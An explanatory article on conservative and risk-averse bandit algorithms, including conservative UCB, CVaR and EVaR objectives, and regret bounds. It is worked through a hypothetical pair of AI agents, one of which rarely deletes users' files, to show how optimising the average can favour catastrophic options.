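# Risk-averse and conservative bandit algorithms when some outcomes are catastrophic

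## Why can the option with the best average be the one that causes a catastrophe?

A bandit algorithm runs an experiment that changes as results come in. It gives each user one of several options, records how well the option did, and over time sends more users to the option with the best average. Websites use such algorithms to pick headlines, prices and advertisements. Researchers built risk-averse and conservative versions to limit harm. Some limit how much the experiment may lose compared with the option already in use. Others weigh the worst outcomes more heavily than an average does, place a separate limit on harm, or hand the decision to a human. These safeguards are needed because an option can have the best average and still, on rare occasions, cause irreversible harm.

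### From a fixed split to an adaptive one

Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, deciding in advance how many users to include and what share of them gets each version. Huang and Weinstein (2025) point out in *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* that even if one version is clearly ahead early on, the test keeps serving the worse one to its full share of users until the planned end date.

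An adaptive experiment changes the share of trials each option gets as evidence accumulates. Its standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), each option is an arm. In every round the algorithm picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward, a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not.

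That last condition creates the central difficulty. An algorithm can exploit, by playing the arm that looks best now, or explore, by playing another arm to learn more about it, which usually lowers the reward in the short run. An algorithm that only exploits can get stuck on a worse arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the algorithm tries the 70% arm first and gets two successes, its estimate for that arm stays above the 50% it assumes for the untried ones, and it may never find the better arms.

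According to Slivkins, the original application of bandit algorithms was designing medical trials that would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

### One round of UCB, one round of Thompson sampling

The field's two dominant algorithms both work from a simple record of past results. Russo and colleagues give an example in which arm A has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, arm B has 400 in 1,000, and arm C has only 2 in 5.

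UCB stands for upper confidence bound. A confidence bound is the upper or lower end of the range in which an arm's true value lies with a stated probability, and UCB plays the arm whose upper bound is highest. The best-known version, UCB1, comes from work by Auer and colleagues in 2002. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) gives its score for arm i as

average reward of arm i + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

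where n counts all rounds so far and nᵢ counts the rounds that went to arm i. The square root is an allowance for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the arm gathers trials. For the record above, A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. C scores 0.40 + 1.74 = 2.14, which is impossible as a success rate but settles the matter: UCB plays C. If C went on succeeding 40% of the time, it would need roughly 145 trials before its score fell below A's and the traffic went back. This is optimism, in the technical sense of judging an uncertain arm by its upper confidence bound. Pessimism judges it by the lower one.

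Thompson sampling keeps a belief about each arm, which is a probability distribution over its possible success rates. For yes-or-no rewards, a count of successes and a count of failures are enough, each starting at 1. In each round the algorithm draws one random number from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. If it drew 0.61 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.55 for C, it would play A, but if C's draw were 0.68, it would play C. After observing the result, it adds 1 to that arm's success or failure count. Russo and colleagues calculate that A has the highest draw about 82% of the time, C about 18% and B almost never. Given the record, these are also the probabilities that each arm is the best.

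Few services can update after every user. According to *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026), they update in batches, often daily or weekly, and give each arm a share of the next batch equal to its probability of being best. With daily updates, if A has an 82% probability of being best, 82% of tomorrow's users would get A. DoorDash's platform uses Thompson sampling this way and typically recalculates once a day.

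Companies disagree about whether to use bandits for experiments. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) reports that many in industry still regard adaptive experiments as impractical. Spotify does not use multi-armed bandits for its experiments, according to its January 2026 post *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*. Most bandits optimise a single metric, and the outcomes Spotify cares about, such as whether a listener still uses the service, take weeks to show. It prefers A/B tests that watch several metrics at once. DoorDash acknowledges a related limitation. Its platform merges several goals into one reward, and Huang and Weinstein say that conclusions about any metric left out of that reward are much harder to draw. This matters a great deal for rare harms, because a bandit cannot shift traffic in response to a harm that its reward omits.

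### Regret, and the assumption that mistakes can be paid back

Researchers judge these algorithms by regret, the reward lost by not playing the best arm from the start. If the best arm earns 0.1 more per round than another, playing the other arm 300 times gives a regret of 30. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) states the usual standard, that an algorithm is failing to learn unless its regret is sublinear. This means its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

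*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives the worst-case regret of UCB and Thompson sampling as proportional to √(KT log T) for K arms and T rounds, which is close to the best any algorithm can do. Increasing the number of rounds a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, raises this bound only about twelvefold. On any particular problem, regret grows even more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

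The proof behind such a bound limits how often the algorithm can play a worse arm before there is strong evidence against it, then multiplies that number by the most each such play can lose. Auer's theorem, as quoted in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no single play can lose more than 1. Because the number of mistakes also grows slowly, the average loss per play becomes negligible over a long enough run. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) makes explicit that optimism assumes later gains can offset early mistakes. It also points out that the argument requires only a bounded expected reward, not strictly bounded rewards.

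The model also assumes that each reward is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes, so even a very bad round has no effect on the rewards available in later rounds.

Maximizing the average works for headlines because a click gained on Friday makes up for one lost on Monday. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that sublinear regret allows arbitrarily many mistakes, and arbitrarily severe ones, as long as the average regret per round goes to zero. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as a large-scale disaster. Later good outcomes cannot repair such a harm, even if they bring the average back up.

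### The file-deletion example

Suppose a company has two versions of an AI agent that carries out tasks on users' computers.

- The careful agent completes the task in 60% of sessions. A completed session earns reward 1 and any other session 0. It never deletes files by mistake.
- The autonomous agent completes 66% of sessions, scored the same way. In 1 session in 20,000, however, it irrecoverably deletes the user's files, and the company scores that session −500.

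The careful agent's mean reward is 0.60, and the autonomous agent's is 0.66 − 500/20,000 = 0.635. An algorithm that maximises the mean therefore chooses the autonomous agent, which is ahead by 0.035 per session, even if every number above is known exactly.

Over a million sessions, the autonomous agent completes 60,000 more tasks and wipes the files of about 50 people. At a penalty of 500 per deletion, its score drops by 25,000, which leaves it 35,000 ahead. It completes 1,200 extra tasks for each deletion, so it loses its lead only if the penalty exceeds 1,200. Whoever set the penalty at 500 decided, perhaps without noticing, that 1,200 completed tasks are worth more than one person's files.

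Measuring performance by regret makes this worse. The autonomous agent is the best arm, so each session sent to the careful agent adds 0.035 to the regret, and a company that used the careful agent for a million sessions would have a regret of 35,000. If UCB runs long enough, it sends nearly all users to the agent that deletes files. This is consistent with UCB's guarantee, which is about the mean reward, and that mean is finite.

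The score of −500 also makes learning slow in practice. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) notes that any finite range of rewards can be rescaled to a standard one without loss of generality. But rescaling the range here, −500 to 1, to the interval from 0 to 1 shrinks the difference between the agents' average scores from 0.035 to 0.00007. UCB1 would then need close to ten billion sessions with each agent before its uncertainty allowance fell to that difference, and by then the autonomous agent would have deleted the files of nearly half a million users. Algorithms that take the observed variance into account need far fewer sessions, but still a lot.

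An engineer might instead leave the formula unchanged and enter the −500 directly. The result then depends on when the first deletion happens. If it happens in the autonomous agent's 100th session, the agent's average drops to about −4.3, and the algorithm won't choose it again within any realistic amount of traffic. If it happens in the 10,000th session, the average is still 0.61 and the agent keeps its lead.

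### A failure of objective and a failure of evidence

The example contains two separate problems, and a method that solves one of them may do nothing about the other.

A failure of objective occurs when the quantity that the algorithm maximises gives too little weight to the catastrophe. Even if the company knew the deletion rate exactly, the autonomous agent would still have the higher mean, so more data would not help. Any remedy would have to change what the algorithm maximises, for instance by replacing the mean with CVaR, which averages over only the worst outcomes.

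A failure of evidence occurs when the data do not contain the catastrophe. After 10,000 sessions with the autonomous agent, the chance that no deletion has happened is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%. In that case the company sees an agent that completes 66% of its tasks and has never harmed anyone. The table gives the average reward the company would calculate from those 10,000 sessions, assuming a completion rate of exactly 66%, with a deletion scored at −500 and, for comparison, at −5,000.

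| Deletions in 10,000 sessions | Chance of this | Average if scored −500 | Average if scored −5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 0.56 or less | −0.34 or less |
| True mean | | 0.635 | 0.41 |

With a score of −500 for a deletion, the careful agent's 0.60 is the higher observed average only in the 9% of cases with two or more deletions. Raising the penalty tenfold, to −5,000, lowers the autonomous agent's expected score to 0.41, well below 0.60, and a single deletion is now enough for the company to see that the careful agent is better. But in the 61% of cases with no deletions, the company still sees 0.66 and picks the autonomous agent, because the penalty affects the observed average only after a deletion occurs. How long a rare event can go unobserved, and what an algorithm can know in the meantime, are statistical questions that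 changing the score cannot answer.

A small simulation by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, nearly isolates the failure of evidence. One of its two arms succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones, the 70% arm also occasionally yields −1,000. The reported regret figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per play and runs of 100 rounds. Maximizing the average is a sound objective here, because the 70% arm's mean in a risky world is far below the other arm's, and an algorithm that knew which world it was in would avoid it.

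The simulation made 99% of worlds risky and varied what the algorithms assumed at the start. Algorithms that started with the correct assumption hit a catastrophe in 4% of runs if they always played the arm with the best expected value, and in 7.5% if they used Thompson sampling. When they instead assumed that only 1% of worlds were risky, both methods hit one in about 65% of runs. Playing the trapped arm 100 times in a row would hit a catastrophe about 63% of the time, so these algorithms in effect had no protection before the first catastrophe. The test is extreme, with an assumption that is wrong by a factor of 99 and only two arms. Still, a company that concludes from 10,000 clean sessions that its agent does not delete files is making the same kind of error.

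Aryal and colleagues also ran a pessimistic algorithm, which evaluated each arm by the worse of the two possibilities instead of assigning a probability to the risky world. It matched the 4% of the algorithm that was given the correct assumption, without needing that assumption itself. But in a second set of worlds, of which 99% were safe, its median regret was about 40, against less than 2 for the ordinary algorithms. A regret of 40 over 100 rounds means playing the worse arm almost every time.

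## What does a conservative bandit protect?

The pessimistic algorithm in that simulation stayed safe by playing the worse arm in almost every round, and few companies would run an experiment that way. A conservative bandit picks arms optimistically, as UCB does, and uses pessimistic estimates only to check whether the next trial is safe. A trial is safe if the experiment's total reward would still be close to what the option already in use would have earned.

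### A floor under the total reward

Wu and colleagues introduce the idea with Zonlex, a fictional company that earns a small payment for each click on its landing page. The manager suspects that another version would earn more, but Zonlex needs cash to operate and can never afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue. The usual A/B test on a small share of the traffic can take too long to find the better version when the two differ only slightly. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments most heavily at the start, before Zonlex has earned anything that could cover a loss.

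In a conservative bandit, the option already in use is the baseline arm, with mean reward μ₀. The company chooses α, the fraction of the baseline's reward that it is willing to lose, which for Zonlex is 0.1. After every round t, the following must hold:

sum of the mean rewards of the arms played in rounds 1 to t ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

The right-hand side is a floor that rises by (1 − α)μ₀ each round. The left-hand side counts each chosen arm's mean rather than the reward received, so bad luck does not break the constraint. Because the constraint applies at every round, an algorithm can't lose heavily in the first month and make up for it in the twelfth.

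The budget is the left-hand side of the constraint minus the right-hand side, so the constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative. Playing the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget, and playing an arm whose mean is below the per-round floor of (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

In the file-deletion example, the careful agent is the baseline, with a mean of 0.60. If α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.54 per session, and each session with the careful agent adds 0.06 to the budget. A new arm with a mean of 0 would use up 0.54 per trial, so it takes nine careful sessions to build up enough budget for one trial.

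### Conservative UCB, step by step

The algorithm cannot calculate the true budget because the true means of the new arms are unknown. Conservative UCB, the algorithm Wu and colleagues propose, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. It follows four steps in each round.

1. For each new arm it takes the average reward so far and adds and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, √(ψ/s). Here s is the number of times the arm has had a turn, and ψ = 2 ln(Ks³/δ), where K is the number of new arms and δ is the accepted probability that any of these bounds is ever wrong. If a lower bound comes out below 0, the algorithm replaces it with 0. For the baseline, both bounds equal μ₀.
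2. It finds the arm with the highest upper bound, exactly as ordinary UCB would.
3. It estimates what the budget would be after playing that arm. To do so it counts every past trial, and the proposed one, at the arm's current lower bound, adds μ₀ for each baseline round, and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀ for every round including this one.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

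The first nine sessions go to the careful agent. They earn 9 × 0.60 = 5.4, which meets the floor for ten sessions, 10 × 0.54 = 5.4, so the autonomous agent gets the tenth. Later trials need fewer careful sessions to offset them, because step 3 values past trials at the current lower bound. If an arm's lower bound was zero during its first 50 trials, those trials count for more once the evidence raises the bound.

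Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that every arm's mean lies between 0 and 1 and that rewards are 1-subgaussian, which means that large deviations from the mean are at least as rare as in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Both assumptions suit clicks. The proof also takes μ₀ as known, which is reasonable for a page that has been running for years. A modified version of the algorithm that has to estimate μ₀ has a regret bound of the same order.

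### Saving first and saving along the way

A simpler way to satisfy the constraint is to play the baseline until the budget could absorb UCB's worst-case regret, and then run UCB without restrictions. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and use it for comparison. UCB's worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, and each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget, so BudgetFirst has to play the baseline for about √(KT)/(αμ₀) rounds. It may lose a constant amount of reward in each of them, so its worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times UCB's.

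With four new arms, 10,000 rounds, μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1/10,000, the worst-case regret is roughly 680, ignoring an unspecified constant in the bound. BudgetFirst would need to play the baseline for about 13,500 rounds before trying a new arm, so it would not try one before the experiment ended.

Conservative UCB pays an added price instead. Its regret is of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The first term is what UCB would lose anyway, and the second is the price of the constraint. To see where the second term comes from, consider the last round in which the algorithm falls back on the baseline. At that moment the pessimistic budget cannot cover another trial, so all the savings from baseline rounds, αμ₀ each, come to less than the most that the trials could have cost. UCB limits that cost, because an arm whose mean is Δ below the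 best gets at most about 4L/Δ² trials. Each new arm can therefore use up only a limited amount of budget, and dividing the sum by αμ₀ gives the largest possible number of baseline rounds. The price also falls when the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm, since each round spent on it then costs little.

Wu and colleagues show that, for any algorithm that satisfies the constraint, there is a set of arms on which its regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2. This lower bound matches Conservative UCB's upper bound up to the logarithmic factor. In the setting with four new arms and 10,000 rounds, the first term is larger only when α is below about 0.6%. The proof uses the constraint only at the final round, so the lower bound would still hold if the total were checked only at the end.

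Simulations by Wu and colleagues show that it matters when the constraint is checked. The baseline had a mean of 0.5, one new arm had 0.6 and three had 0.4. They varied α over 10,000 rounds, then fixed α at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point. As the runs got longer, Conservative UCB's average regret came close to that of unconstrained UCB, and not knowing μ₀ made little difference. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, did much better than Conservative UCB, but only because it has to meet the constraint just in the last round. It explores freely at the start and breaks the constraint then, when a violation would harm Zonlex most.

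### Users who differ, and a more exact budget

A page that suits one visitor may not suit another, so a contextual bandit algorithm receives information about the visitor before it chooses. In the linear version, each option has numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for every option. Trying one option therefore provides evidence about all options that share its features.

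*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) introduced CLUCB, a conservative algorithm for this setting. Its baseline is a policy that may choose a different option for each user. CLUCB keeps a set of all the weights that fit the data so far and proposes the option that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then calculates the lowest total reward that any weights in the set would give for all its past trials plus the proposed one. If that total, together with the reward from the baseline rounds, stays above the floor, CLUCB plays the proposed option. Otherwise, it follows the baseline.

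CLUCB falls back on the baseline in a limited number of rounds, however long the experiment runs. Wu and colleagues' bound on the corresponding number grows logarithmically with the length of the experiment. Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on 100 options, with the tenth best as the baseline, in 1,000 simulated runs of 40,000 rounds. It satisfied the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds for every α they tried. Ordinary linear UCB broke the constraint in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

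Conservative algorithms play the baseline more than they need to. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) compared Conservative UCB with an idealised version given the true budget. The idealised version had almost the same regret as plain UCB, so in that test nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from its pessimistic estimate of the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

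Garcelon and colleagues made two changes to the earlier algorithm. First, the new algorithm counts the rewards that past trials actually brought in, minus an allowance for luck. Second, when UCB's preferred arm fails the budget test, the new algorithm plays the most promising arm that passes, if that arm could be better than the baseline. They generated 70 random problems with ten arms, a million rounds and α = 0.05, and reported the one where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. Even there, the first change alone cut the regret by 43%, the second alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%.

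### When nobody is sure how good the baseline is

If the baseline's mean is also uncertain, a cautious algorithm may count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a proposed option is identical to the baseline, and the data place both mean rewards between 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.05, a test that treats them separately compares the option's lowest plausible mean, 0.5, with 95% of the baseline's highest, 0.665, and deducts 0.165 from the budget for a trial that carries no risk. The option's true mean exceeds 95% of the baseline's by 5% of their shared mean, which is at least 0.025.

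Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, avoids this by bounding the difference itself, using one set of plausible weights for both options. Cheng's algorithm, Reserve-C4B, has an extended version that also re-evaluates all past decisions whenever new data arrive. It keeps the higher of the old and new budget estimates, so that early pessimistic estimates do not permanently lower the budget.

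For each setting, Cheng ran 256 simulations of 20 past observations followed by 200 live rounds. The table gives the share of live rounds in which each method fell back on the baseline.

| Budget test | Past data cover varied options | Past data cover only the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds for option and baseline | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Separate bounds, past decisions re-evaluated as in CLUCB | 81.6% | 83.8% |
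| One bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| One bound on the difference, past decisions re-evaluated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

The right-hand column applies to a company that has only ever run one version of its product. Bounding the difference achieves little by itself in this case, because data about the baseline provide no information about features that the baseline lacks. Re-evaluating past decisions helps more. None of the four methods broke the constraint in any simulation, while an unconstrained algorithm broke it in 16.4% of the runs with baseline-only data.

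The evidence is narrow. The simulated rewards followed the linear model exactly, and Cheng notes that the study does not cover, among other things, nonlinear rewards, drifting conditions or wrong assumptions about noise. Cheng also calculates that zero violations in 256 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1.16% in any one setting. That upper limit is more than 200 times the rate at which the autonomous agent deletes files.

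### What exactly has to stay above the floor?

The constraint can apply to different totals, which affects both the added regret and what the guarantee means. Garcelon and colleagues require the algorithm to be above the floor only at fixed checkpoints, since a manager might check performance only every few days. Between checkpoints it can explore more, as long as playing the baseline for the remaining rounds would bring the total back up in time. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the constraint adds nothing to the regret bound. Other work, such as *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), is stricter and applies the floor to each round separately.

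Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the constraint to the reward the company actually receives, where earlier work had applied it to the expected reward. Their example is a start-up that must meet its debt payments, for which a good expected reward is not enough. Their algorithm, GenCB, can wrap around any standard bandit algorithm. Before each trial, it checks whether the total would stay above the floor if the trial earned nothing, and if not, it plays the baseline. Since no reward in their model can be below 0, the constraint holds with certainty, and the extra regret does not grow with the length of the experiment.

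A floor can also be a fixed amount. *SHPRR* (2026) considers an experiment that searches for the best arm while limiting, after every trial, how far the rewards received so far may fall short of an outside baseline. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm whose expected loss relative to the baseline grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The algorithm needs a baseline that already gives every arm some share of the rounds, so the company would already have to be giving some users the autonomous agent rather than giving everyone the careful one. Hu and colleagues show that without this condition, protecting the baseline this tightly can prevent an algorithm from learning much about better arms.

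### When users only say which answer they prefer

Developers of language models often show people two answers and ask which is better, because comparisons are more consistent than ratings. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the conservative constraint to this kind of feedback. An option's score is its probability of beating the best available option, so the highest possible score is one half. In every round, the total score so far, counting only the better option in each pair shown, must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

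Kazerouni and colleagues' test does not carry over to settings where the algorithm only sees comparisons between options. Comparisons show how far apart two options are but not how good either is on an absolute scale, so a lower bound on total reward may stay loose no matter how much data the algorithm collects. Deb and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm using that test keeps falling back on the baseline, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own algorithms calculate the budget from differences between options.

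The fallback also has to change, because a user shown the baseline twice chooses at random, which gives the algorithm no information. The constraint counts only the better option in each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline satisfies it. The algorithms therefore pair the baseline with the most informative option.

In simulations with 50 options, α = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the unconstrained algorithm's total score fell to 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed under the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99.1%, but had 1.39 times the unconstrained algorithm's regret. Playing the baseline throughout would have produced 3.5 times the conservative version's regret. Deb and colleagues tuned their algorithms beyond the settings their proofs cover, so the proofs don't guarantee the safety seen in these simulations.

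Counting only the better option makes sense for text on a screen, because a user can ignore a bad answer. It would be a poor rule for agents that take actions. If a company ran the careful and autonomous agents side by side and let the user keep the better result, the pair would satisfy the constraint even if the autonomous agent had deleted the user's files.

### The file-deletion example

Suppose the company runs Conservative UCB unmodified on its two agents, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. The autonomous agent gets its first trial in session 10. If its average stays at 0.66 because no deletion has happened, the algorithm assigns about 1,900 sessions in total to the careful agent, interleaved with the first 1,200 or so autonomous ones. After that the lower bound is high enough that the budget never runs short again, and from about session 3,100 every user gets the autonomous agent. The chance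 of no deletion in those 1,200 trials is 94%.

If the autonomous agent deleted a user's files within the first 2,200 or so trials, its average would fall far enough for the bandit to send users back to the careful agent. The chance of a deletion that early is only about 10%, so in most runs the autonomous agent keeps nearly all of the traffic, and over a million sessions it deletes the files of about 50 people.

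The constraint holds the whole time. The autonomous agent's true mean is 0.635, deletions included, so its expected total after a million sessions is about 635,000, above the floor of 540,000. It could delete files almost five times as often, 240 times in a million sessions, and still meet the floor. A smaller α would not help, because the autonomous agent's mean is higher than the careful agent's and it would pass even if the company allowed no loss relative to the careful agent.

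However, the proof assumes 1-subgaussian rewards, which would practically never fall 500 below their mean, whereas the autonomous agent's reward does so once in 20,000 sessions. To account for its own score of −500, a company would have to allow for an arm with a mean of −500. One trial could then use up 500.54 of budget, and building up enough budget for the first trial would take 8,343 careful sessions. The company would also have to widen the allowance for uncertainty about 250-fold, to half the range of possible rewards.

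With these changes, the autonomous agent would get only about 1,000 of the first million sessions, and the chance of any deletion would be about 5%. This protection comes from how little the algorithm has learned, and it weakens as data accumulate. After several hundred million sessions, the lower bound would rise above the floor and the algorithm would switch every user to the autonomous agent, because its mean is higher. The company also has to know in advance that a deletion is possible and what it would score. A company that has seen 10,000 sessions without a deletion may not know this.

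The version that uses actual rewards has the same weakness. If the company adapts Du and colleagues' rule to assume that the worst outcome of a trial is −500 instead of 0, the algorithm first builds up a budget over 8,343 careful sessions. It can then give the autonomous agent nearly every session until a deletion happens. The deletion takes 500 points off the total, but the budget covers the loss and the total stays above the floor, so the guarantee holds with certainty even though the user has lost the files. If the budget had run low, the algorithm would then start building it up again.

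Wu and colleagues designed their method to let a company like Zonlex experiment without endangering its revenue, and it does so even in this example. But the method protects the average, and its constraint counts a file deletion only as a reduction in that average. It therefore doesn't limit how many users lose their files, as long as enough others complete their tasks.

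## What changes when a bandit maximises CVaR instead of the average?

A conservative bandit still maximises the average. Risk-averse bandits maximise a different score, and the most closely studied is conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### The average of the worst sessions

CVaR at level q is the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes. At q = 5%, a company would rank its sessions from worst to best, keep the worst twentieth and average those. At q = 1 it would keep every session, and CVaR would be the ordinary average. For an arm with reward X, Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, use the formula

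CVaR at level q = the highest value, over all thresholds x, of x − (1/q) × E[(x − X)⁺]

where (x − X)⁺ is the amount by which the reward falls short of x, or zero if it doesn't, and E stands for the average. The best threshold is the reward that separates the worst fraction q from the rest, which financial analysts call the value at risk, or VaR.

For the autonomous agent at q = 5%, the threshold is 0, because 34% of its sessions earn 0 or less. Only the 1 session in 20,000 that deletes files earns less than 0, and it earns −500, so the average shortfall across all sessions is 500/20,000 = 0.025 and the CVaR is 0 − 0.025/0.05 = −0.5. The careful agent's worst 5% of sessions all earn exactly 0, so its CVaR is 0. A bandit that maximises CVaR at 5% therefore prefers the careful agent.

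Papers define the CVaR level in opposite ways, and even a single paper can be inconsistent. In *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022), CVaR applies to losses, and a level of 95% refers to the worst 5%. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) defines the level as the worst fraction, so a simulation at level 0.75 should average over the worst 75% of outcomes. But the sensitivity constant of 4 given for that simulation is the one for the worst 25%.

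### Other ways to score risk

Mean-variance is the oldest alternative. Tan and colleagues write it as γ × mean − variance, where a larger γ means more tolerance for risk. Variance rises with unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones, so an agent that gave a user a benefit worth +500 once in 20,000 sessions would lose nearly as many points for it as the autonomous agent loses for deletions.

Entropic risk passes each reward X through an exponential and scores an option as −(1/z) × ln E[e^(−zX)], where a larger z means more caution. The score of an option with a rare disaster is very sensitive to z. The autonomous agent scores −0.08 at z = 0.01 and −401 at z = 0.1.

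Entropic value at risk (EVaR) optimises over z instead of fixing it. Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, describe it as stricter than CVaR, meaning that an arm never scores as safer under EVaR than under CVaR at the same level. The table gives both agents' scores on each measure, written so that higher is better.

| Measure | Careful agent | Autonomous agent |
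|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.635 |
| Mean-variance, γ = 1 | 0.36 | −12.1 |
| Entropic risk, z = 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0 | −0.5 |
| EVaR at 5% | 0 | about −184 |

CVaR and EVaR differ so much because they are worst-case averages under different limits. CVaR at level q is the lowest mean the arm could have if each outcome could become at most 1/q times as likely. At 5%, that raises the deletion rate twentyfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000, and 500/1,000 gives the 0.5. EVaR instead limits the total change in the distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. This lets a single rare outcome become far more likely, here rising to about 37% of sessions. Choosing CVaR at 5% therefore means planning for deletions twenty times as frequent as the true rate, an assumption a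 manager can at least discuss.

VaR gives both agents a score of 0 because it measures only where the worst 5% of outcomes begins, not how bad those outcomes are. Tan and colleagues add that VaR is not "coherent", since the VaR of two combined risks can be worse than the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two independent tasks each have a 4% chance of a loss. VaR at 5% shows no loss for either task alone, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is 7.8%, so it shows a loss for the pair. CVaR avoids both problems, which is why it is the usual choice for measuring the tail of a distribution.

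### How the level trades ordinary failures against a deletion

Both agents fail at ordinary tasks far more often than the autonomous one deletes files, so q determines whether the worst fraction of outcomes contains any successes. The table assumes the company knows both distributions exactly. The last column gives the penalty per deletion above which the careful agent has the higher CVaR.

| Level q | Careful agent | Autonomous agent | Break-even penalty |
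|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | −0.04 | 200 |
| 36.5% | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 38% | 0 | 0.04 | 800 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.09 | 1,200 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.635 | 1,200 |

With a penalty of 500 completed tasks per deletion, the ranking flips at q = 36.5%. Almost all of the change in the break-even penalty happens as q rises from 34% to 40%, the two agents' failure rates. Above 40%, the break-even penalty is 1,200 completed tasks per deletion, the same as under the ordinary average, so a company that set q at 50% to be cautious would make the same choice as it would with the average.

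At CVaR levels below 34%, completing more tasks no longer offsets deletions, because both agents' worst sessions are all failures and differ only in deletions. At 5%, the careful agent would beat a rival that completed 90% of tasks and deleted files once in 20 million sessions. CVaR at 5% also gives no credit for completing more tasks, so an agent that did nothing would score 0, the same as the careful agent.

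The protection also depends on the agents being fairly unreliable. Suppose the careful agent improves to completing 96% of tasks and the autonomous one to 99%, with the same deletion rate and the same penalty of 500. The worst 5% of sessions now includes successes for both. The careful agent's CVaR at 5% becomes 0.2 and the autonomous agent's 0.3, so the bandit chooses the agent that deletes files. A company that set q when its agents were weak would have to lower it as they improved to keep this protection.

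### Regret measured in CVaR

Maximising CVaR also changes the definition of regret. Baudry and colleagues define the CVaR regret of a run as the gap between the best arm's CVaR and the played arm's CVaR, summed over all rounds. In the file-deletion example at q = 5%, each session with the autonomous agent adds 0.5, whether or not the agent deletes anything. Sessions with the careful agent add nothing, whereas a million of them would add 35,000 under the ordinary definition.

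Baudry and colleagues describe two earlier ways to apply optimism to CVaR. The simpler one, U-UCB, calculates the CVaR of the rewards seen so far and adds an allowance for uncertainty, much as UCB does for the average. The other, CVaR-UCB, makes the whole distribution optimistic by moving a small share of probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible reward, then calculates the CVaR of the result. The share is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) after n trials, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.001 and 1,000 sessions, the share is about 6%, so the algorithm would ignore the 60 or so worst sessions. The share would fall below the true deletion rate only after about 1.5 billion sessions.

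Both methods have a regret bound of order K ln T/(q²Δ), where K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds, q is the CVaR level and Δ is the smallest CVaR gap between arms. At a level of 5%, the factor 1/q² is 400.

### Thompson sampling for CVaR

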